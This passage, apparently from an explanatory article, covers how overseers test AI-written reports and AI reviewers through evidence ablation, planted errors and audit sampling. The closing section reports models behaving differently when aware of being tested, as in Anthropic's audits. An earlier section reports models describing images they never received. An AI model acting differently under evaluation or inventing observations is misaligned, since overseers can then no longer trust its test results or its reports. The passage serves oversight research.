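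**Delete the link.** This tests a reviewer instead of a writer. The overseer takes the improved depot report and cuts the assumptions that connect the evidence to the conclusion:

> An automated count of trucks in satellite photographs gives 4 at the depot on 10 April and 14 on 3 May. An official quoted in the press says an exercise starts in June. The army is probably stockpiling for the exercise.

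The first two sentences would pass a source check, and "probably" marks the third as a judgment. A good reviewer should still object that nothing connects more trucks with more stock. The overseer also needs to show the reviewer sound reports, because a reviewer that complains about missing reasoning every time would catch every deletion. That gives two figures:

- **Detection rate** = altered reports in which the reviewer finds the change ÷ all altered reports
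- **False-alarm rate** = sound reports in which the reviewer objects to a missing link ÷ all sound reports

### What models write when the evidence is gone

Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, tested fact-checking by removing the evidence that models cited. A model received a claim and the numbered sentences of a document. It decided whether the sentences supported the claim, refuted it or did not contain enough information, and cited the ones it had relied on. A program then deleted the cited sentences and repeated the question, up to four times. One claim was that Queen is a British rock band formed in London. After the program deleted the supporting sentence, a small Llama model still answered "supported" and cited an unrelated sentence.

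The table shows how much of its original accuracy each model kept on FEVER, a set of claims about Wikipedia articles. Accuracy here means still giving the original verdict, so a model that relied only on the document should score about zero.

| Model | Kept after one deletion | Kept after four |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 45% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 25% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56% | 32% |
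| The same Llama after ordinary fine-tuning | 89% | 89% |
| The same Llama trained on removed evidence | 1% | 0% |

The first column exaggerates the problem, because a document may contain other sentences that support the claim. The second is fairer, and GPT-4o-mini and Llama still did badly on it. These are also small, older models.

Ordinary fine-tuning made Llama much worse because every training example included the evidence, so "not enough information" was never the right answer. Deng and colleagues paired each example with a copy that lacked the evidence and trained the model to decline on the copy. This training closely resembles the test, but the model also learned to decline on three other collections, where it kept only 4 to 8 per cent of its accuracy after one deletion. With all the evidence present, however, it judged 74.9 per cent of climate claims correctly, compared with 84.5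 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning.

An overseer can run the same test with pictures. *MIRAGE* (2026) asked models questions about images without supplying them. The models often described an image anyway, and these descriptions were not noticeably different from the ones they wrote when they had an image. A depot report written without the photographs could therefore mention "rows of covered trucks", and nobody could tell from the sentence that the model had not seen any photographs.

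The overseer can tell by comparing the two reports, but must do so carefully. *Mirage Probes* (2026) treats matching answers with and without the image as only indirect evidence that the model ignored the image when it had it. The model may have used the image the first time and guessed the same answer the second. This ambiguity matters little for a test of labelling, since the second report is wrong either way.

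Jurkevicius and Hsu (2026), in *Automated Call for Action*, tested a system that writes whole reports by removing some of the evidence it was given. The system screens incidents at two Dutch coke plants by combining air measurements, weather and residents' complaints, then cites permit conditions and recommends whether inspectors should investigate. Across 74 incidents, removing the air measurements changed the recommendations most. Removing the details of complaints had no measurable effect, and no removal changed the cited permit conditions much.

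That may be reasonable, since the plant and the type of incident largely determine which conditions apply. But it means a report could lose its measurements and still look equally well founded, with almost the same legal citations. The result for complaints is also ambiguous, because the model may have overlooked them or the permits may give it no rule for using them. Jurkevicius and Hsu favor the second explanation. A removal test shows which evidence affects a report, but a specialist still has to decide what the report should be based on.

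### Whether reviewers notice a missing link

Security operations centres monitor an organisation's computers and write reports on alerts. Okada, Oba and Yanai (2026), in *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!*, interviewed 15 practitioners and turned their criteria into a checklist for a model reviewer. They then put defects into 44 good reports. For one type of defect, they kept the observed facts and the conclusion but removed the explanation of how the facts led to the conclusion, along with assumptions and words such as "because" and "therefore".

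They compared two reviewers. The simple one scored a report directly against checklist items. The full one also broke each item into specific questions about that report, then combined both assessments. The researchers compared the reviewers' comments by hand with reference comments describing each defect:

| Defect in the report | Full reviewer | Simple reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly identified | 29 | 16 |
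| Partly identified | 9 | 15 |
| Missed | 6 | 13 |

The paper's headline figure of 86.4 per cent for the full reviewer includes defects it only partly identified. It clearly identified 66 per cent of the defects, compared with 36 per cent for the simple reviewer. Among the 12 reports with a missing rationale, the full reviewer found the defect at least partly in 10. One of these reports described the devices involved and concluded that the alert was harmless, without explaining what had triggered it. The simple reviewer accepted this because the report described the devices' roles and weaknesses.

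All 44 reports had a defect, so the experiment could not measure a false-alarm rate, but there are signs that it would not be zero. Three experienced practitioners rated the full reviewer's comments as more specific than the simple reviewer's (4.67 against 2.67 out of 5) but slightly less accurate (3.67 against 4.00), and one complained that the full reviewer exaggerated minor issues.

Automatic reviewers of scientific papers did much worse in a stricter experiment. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, used a model to make 391 damaged versions of 133 papers. Some edits presented a correlation as a cause, and others weakened a result but left the conclusion unchanged. They also made 540 harmless versions, for example by switching between American and British spelling. Human annotators checked a sample of the damaging edits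 and judged that about 90 per cent undermined the paper.

The researchers compared how damaged reasoning and harmless edits affected each AI reviewer's number of comments on soundness, share of positive comments and overall score. The models tested included GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3. No reviewer reacted significantly more to damaged reasoning than to harmless edits. A simulated reviewer that always mentioned the flaw produced a clear difference, so the method could have detected one.

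The two studies contradict each other less than they appear to, because their methods differed. Okada and colleagues asked about 10 to 15 selected points in short reports and recorded whether a comment matched the defect. Dycke and Gurevych asked for a general review of a long paper and measured the average change, so a reviewer that occasionally noticed a flaw could still show no significant effect. For the depot, this difference favours asking the reviewer "What would have to be true for 14 trucks to mean stockpiling?" over asking whether the report is good.

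### Planted errors in long documents

FIND, a collection of altered documents, tests a simpler skill. For *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents*, Lovering, Ebner and colleagues (2026) had financial experts insert an inconsistency into each of 500 documents, mostly financial and economic reports. In one, the text gave a town's free cash as $32,813,163, but the table below it gave $38,813,163. Each case took about two hours to create and check.

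GPT-5 found 64 per cent of the planted errors in the 375 documents reserved for testing, Gemini 2.5 Pro found 61 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4 found 39 per cent. GPT-5 found 68 per cent of the numerical errors but 54 per cent of the structural ones, which include missing information and references to the wrong table. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both did worse on longer documents.

False alarms are harder to count here because the original documents already contained mistakes that nobody had planted, so the researchers had experts grade what GPT-5 flagged in a sample. On average, 52.5 per cent of the flags were real inconsistencies. The model raised about 2.6 flags per document, so a person checking them would find one or two that were wrong or doubtful. The experts initially agreed on only 58.8 per cent of the flags and had to discuss the rest. The model did better on 50 research papers, where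 136 of its 196 flags were real.

A reviewer with these skills would notice if the depot report gave 14 trucks in one paragraph and 12 in another. But it might well pass the version with the missing link, because that version contains no contradiction. A high score on FIND is therefore weak evidence that a model can find hidden premises.

### From a draft to a verified report

Tests of single skills can also overstate how well a system will do a whole job. *CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) took its cases from the daily work of security analysts at a large technology company. The models had to select relevant articles, search for more material and draft parts of a threat report. Experts supplied the right answers for selecting articles and identifying technical details, and a judge model calibrated with experts rated the drafted text.

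The models kept at least 91 per cent of the articles that analysts would have accepted, but at least 60 per cent of what they kept was irrelevant. When they matched an attacker's behaviour to a standard catalogue of techniques, no more than 35 per cent of their matches were right, and they found at most 23 per cent of the techniques. In one case, a model took the identifier of a software revision from an article and listed it as the fingerprint of a malicious file. Searching the article for that string would not expose the error, because the string is there but the description of it is an inference presented as a technical fact.

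The best descriptions of who was behind an attack scored 4.75 out of 5 for clarity but only 3.66 for accuracy and 2.97 for attributing statements to sources. Explanations of how the attack worked scored higher, at 4.63 for accuracy and 4.42 for sourcing. The articles usually describe how an attack worked, but naming the attacker takes more inference. Analysts still had to expand and check the drafts before using them. The study tested only GPT-4o, o3-mini and two fine-tuned models, so newer models may do considerably better.

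In *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues (2026) conclude from these results that no model reached a standard analysts would accept for complex attackers. They contrast this with a multiple-choice test of security knowledge on which GPT-4o scored 91 per cent and human experts averaged 72 per cent.

Their survey covers 74 studies of AI in intelligence work based on public sources. More than 20 name invented content as a concern, but only one measured how often a complete system produced it. That study found a rate of 4 per cent, under favourable conditions that others cannot reproduce. Most research is about collecting and analysing material, with much less about verifying it or reporting on it. The authors chose the studies partly by hand, so these counts may not represent the whole field. They recommend using models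 to help collect and sort material while analysts remain responsible for verification and reporting.

### How many sentences to audit

Planted cases cannot show how often a model mislabels sentences in its ordinary reports. For that, an auditor has to draw sentences from real reports and compare each with the source record. If a share p of all sentences has the wrong label and the auditor draws n of them independently, the chance of finding at least one is

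1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 5 per cent of sentences have the wrong label, the auditor must check at least 59 random sentences to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one that is mislabelled. If only 1 per cent have the wrong label, the auditor needs 299.

Finding no errors in 59 sentences would be unlikely if the true error rate were 5 per cent or more, but the true rate could still be above zero. A sample of this size is also too small to measure the rate well. If an auditor finds three errors in 59 sentences, the rate is probably between 1 and 14 per cent.

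The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every error. If they recognise only two thirds, a 5 per cent error rate becomes a detected error rate of 3.3 per cent, and the number of sentences needed rises from 59 to 89.

Errors that cluster in a few reports cause a bigger problem. Suppose that nine reports in ten have no labelling errors and that half the sentences in the tenth are mislabelled, which still makes 5 per cent overall. To save time, an auditor might check 60 sentences by choosing six reports at random and reading ten sentences in each. The chance of including at least one bad report is only 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47 per cent, and reading more of the same six reports would hardly help. The auditor would need 29 reports to raise that chance to 95 per cent, or 290 sentences at ten per report.

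Errors are likely to cluster in practice, because one wrong entry in a model's notes can affect every sentence that depends on it. The easiest remedy is to take one sentence from each of 59 randomly chosen reports, if the reports are similar in length. The checker then has to open 59 source records, which may take longer than checking the sentences.

To catch hidden premises, the auditor should also draw some conclusions and work out what each one needs.

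### What these tests miss

A model can make different choices when it is aware of being tested, as happened in Anthropic's audits. *MIRAGE* found that naming the data set in the prompt significantly raised scores on questions whose images were missing. The paper attributes this to patterns and leaked questions that the models had learned in training. An overseer can reduce both effects by taking a finished request from ordinary work, removing one entry from its record and putting it back in the queue. They also have to remove traces of that entry, such as an email that mentions "the attached article".

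Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. In the study by Lovering and colleagues, the best models found only 7 to 11 per cent of the real errors that analysts had discovered in 45 financial reports. Most of those errors were in long tables, which partly explains the drop. GPT-5 found the mistake in 12 of 25 research papers that their authors had later corrected. Dycke and Gurevych point out that a reviewer that misses clear, artificial faults will probably miss real ones, but one that catches them may still fail on real papers.

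Adding a second AI reviewer helps less than one might expect, because models often miss the same errors. On FIND, the seven closed models missed between 36 and 81 per cent of the planted errors. If their misses had been independent, all seven would have missed the same error in three or four of the 375 documents, but they did so in 78. Those documents were nearly three times as long as the others, so the models may have shared trouble with length as well as gaps in knowledge. Either way, agreement among several models that a report is sound is much weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent reviewers.

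The writer and the reviewer can also overlook the same assumption. If both models assume that trucks gather at a depot to deliver goods, the reviewer will not notice when the report leaves that assumption unstated. People who build the tests face the same limit, because they can only plant gaps they have thought of. Experienced logistics officers would therefore write better depot cases than a model from the same family as the one under test.
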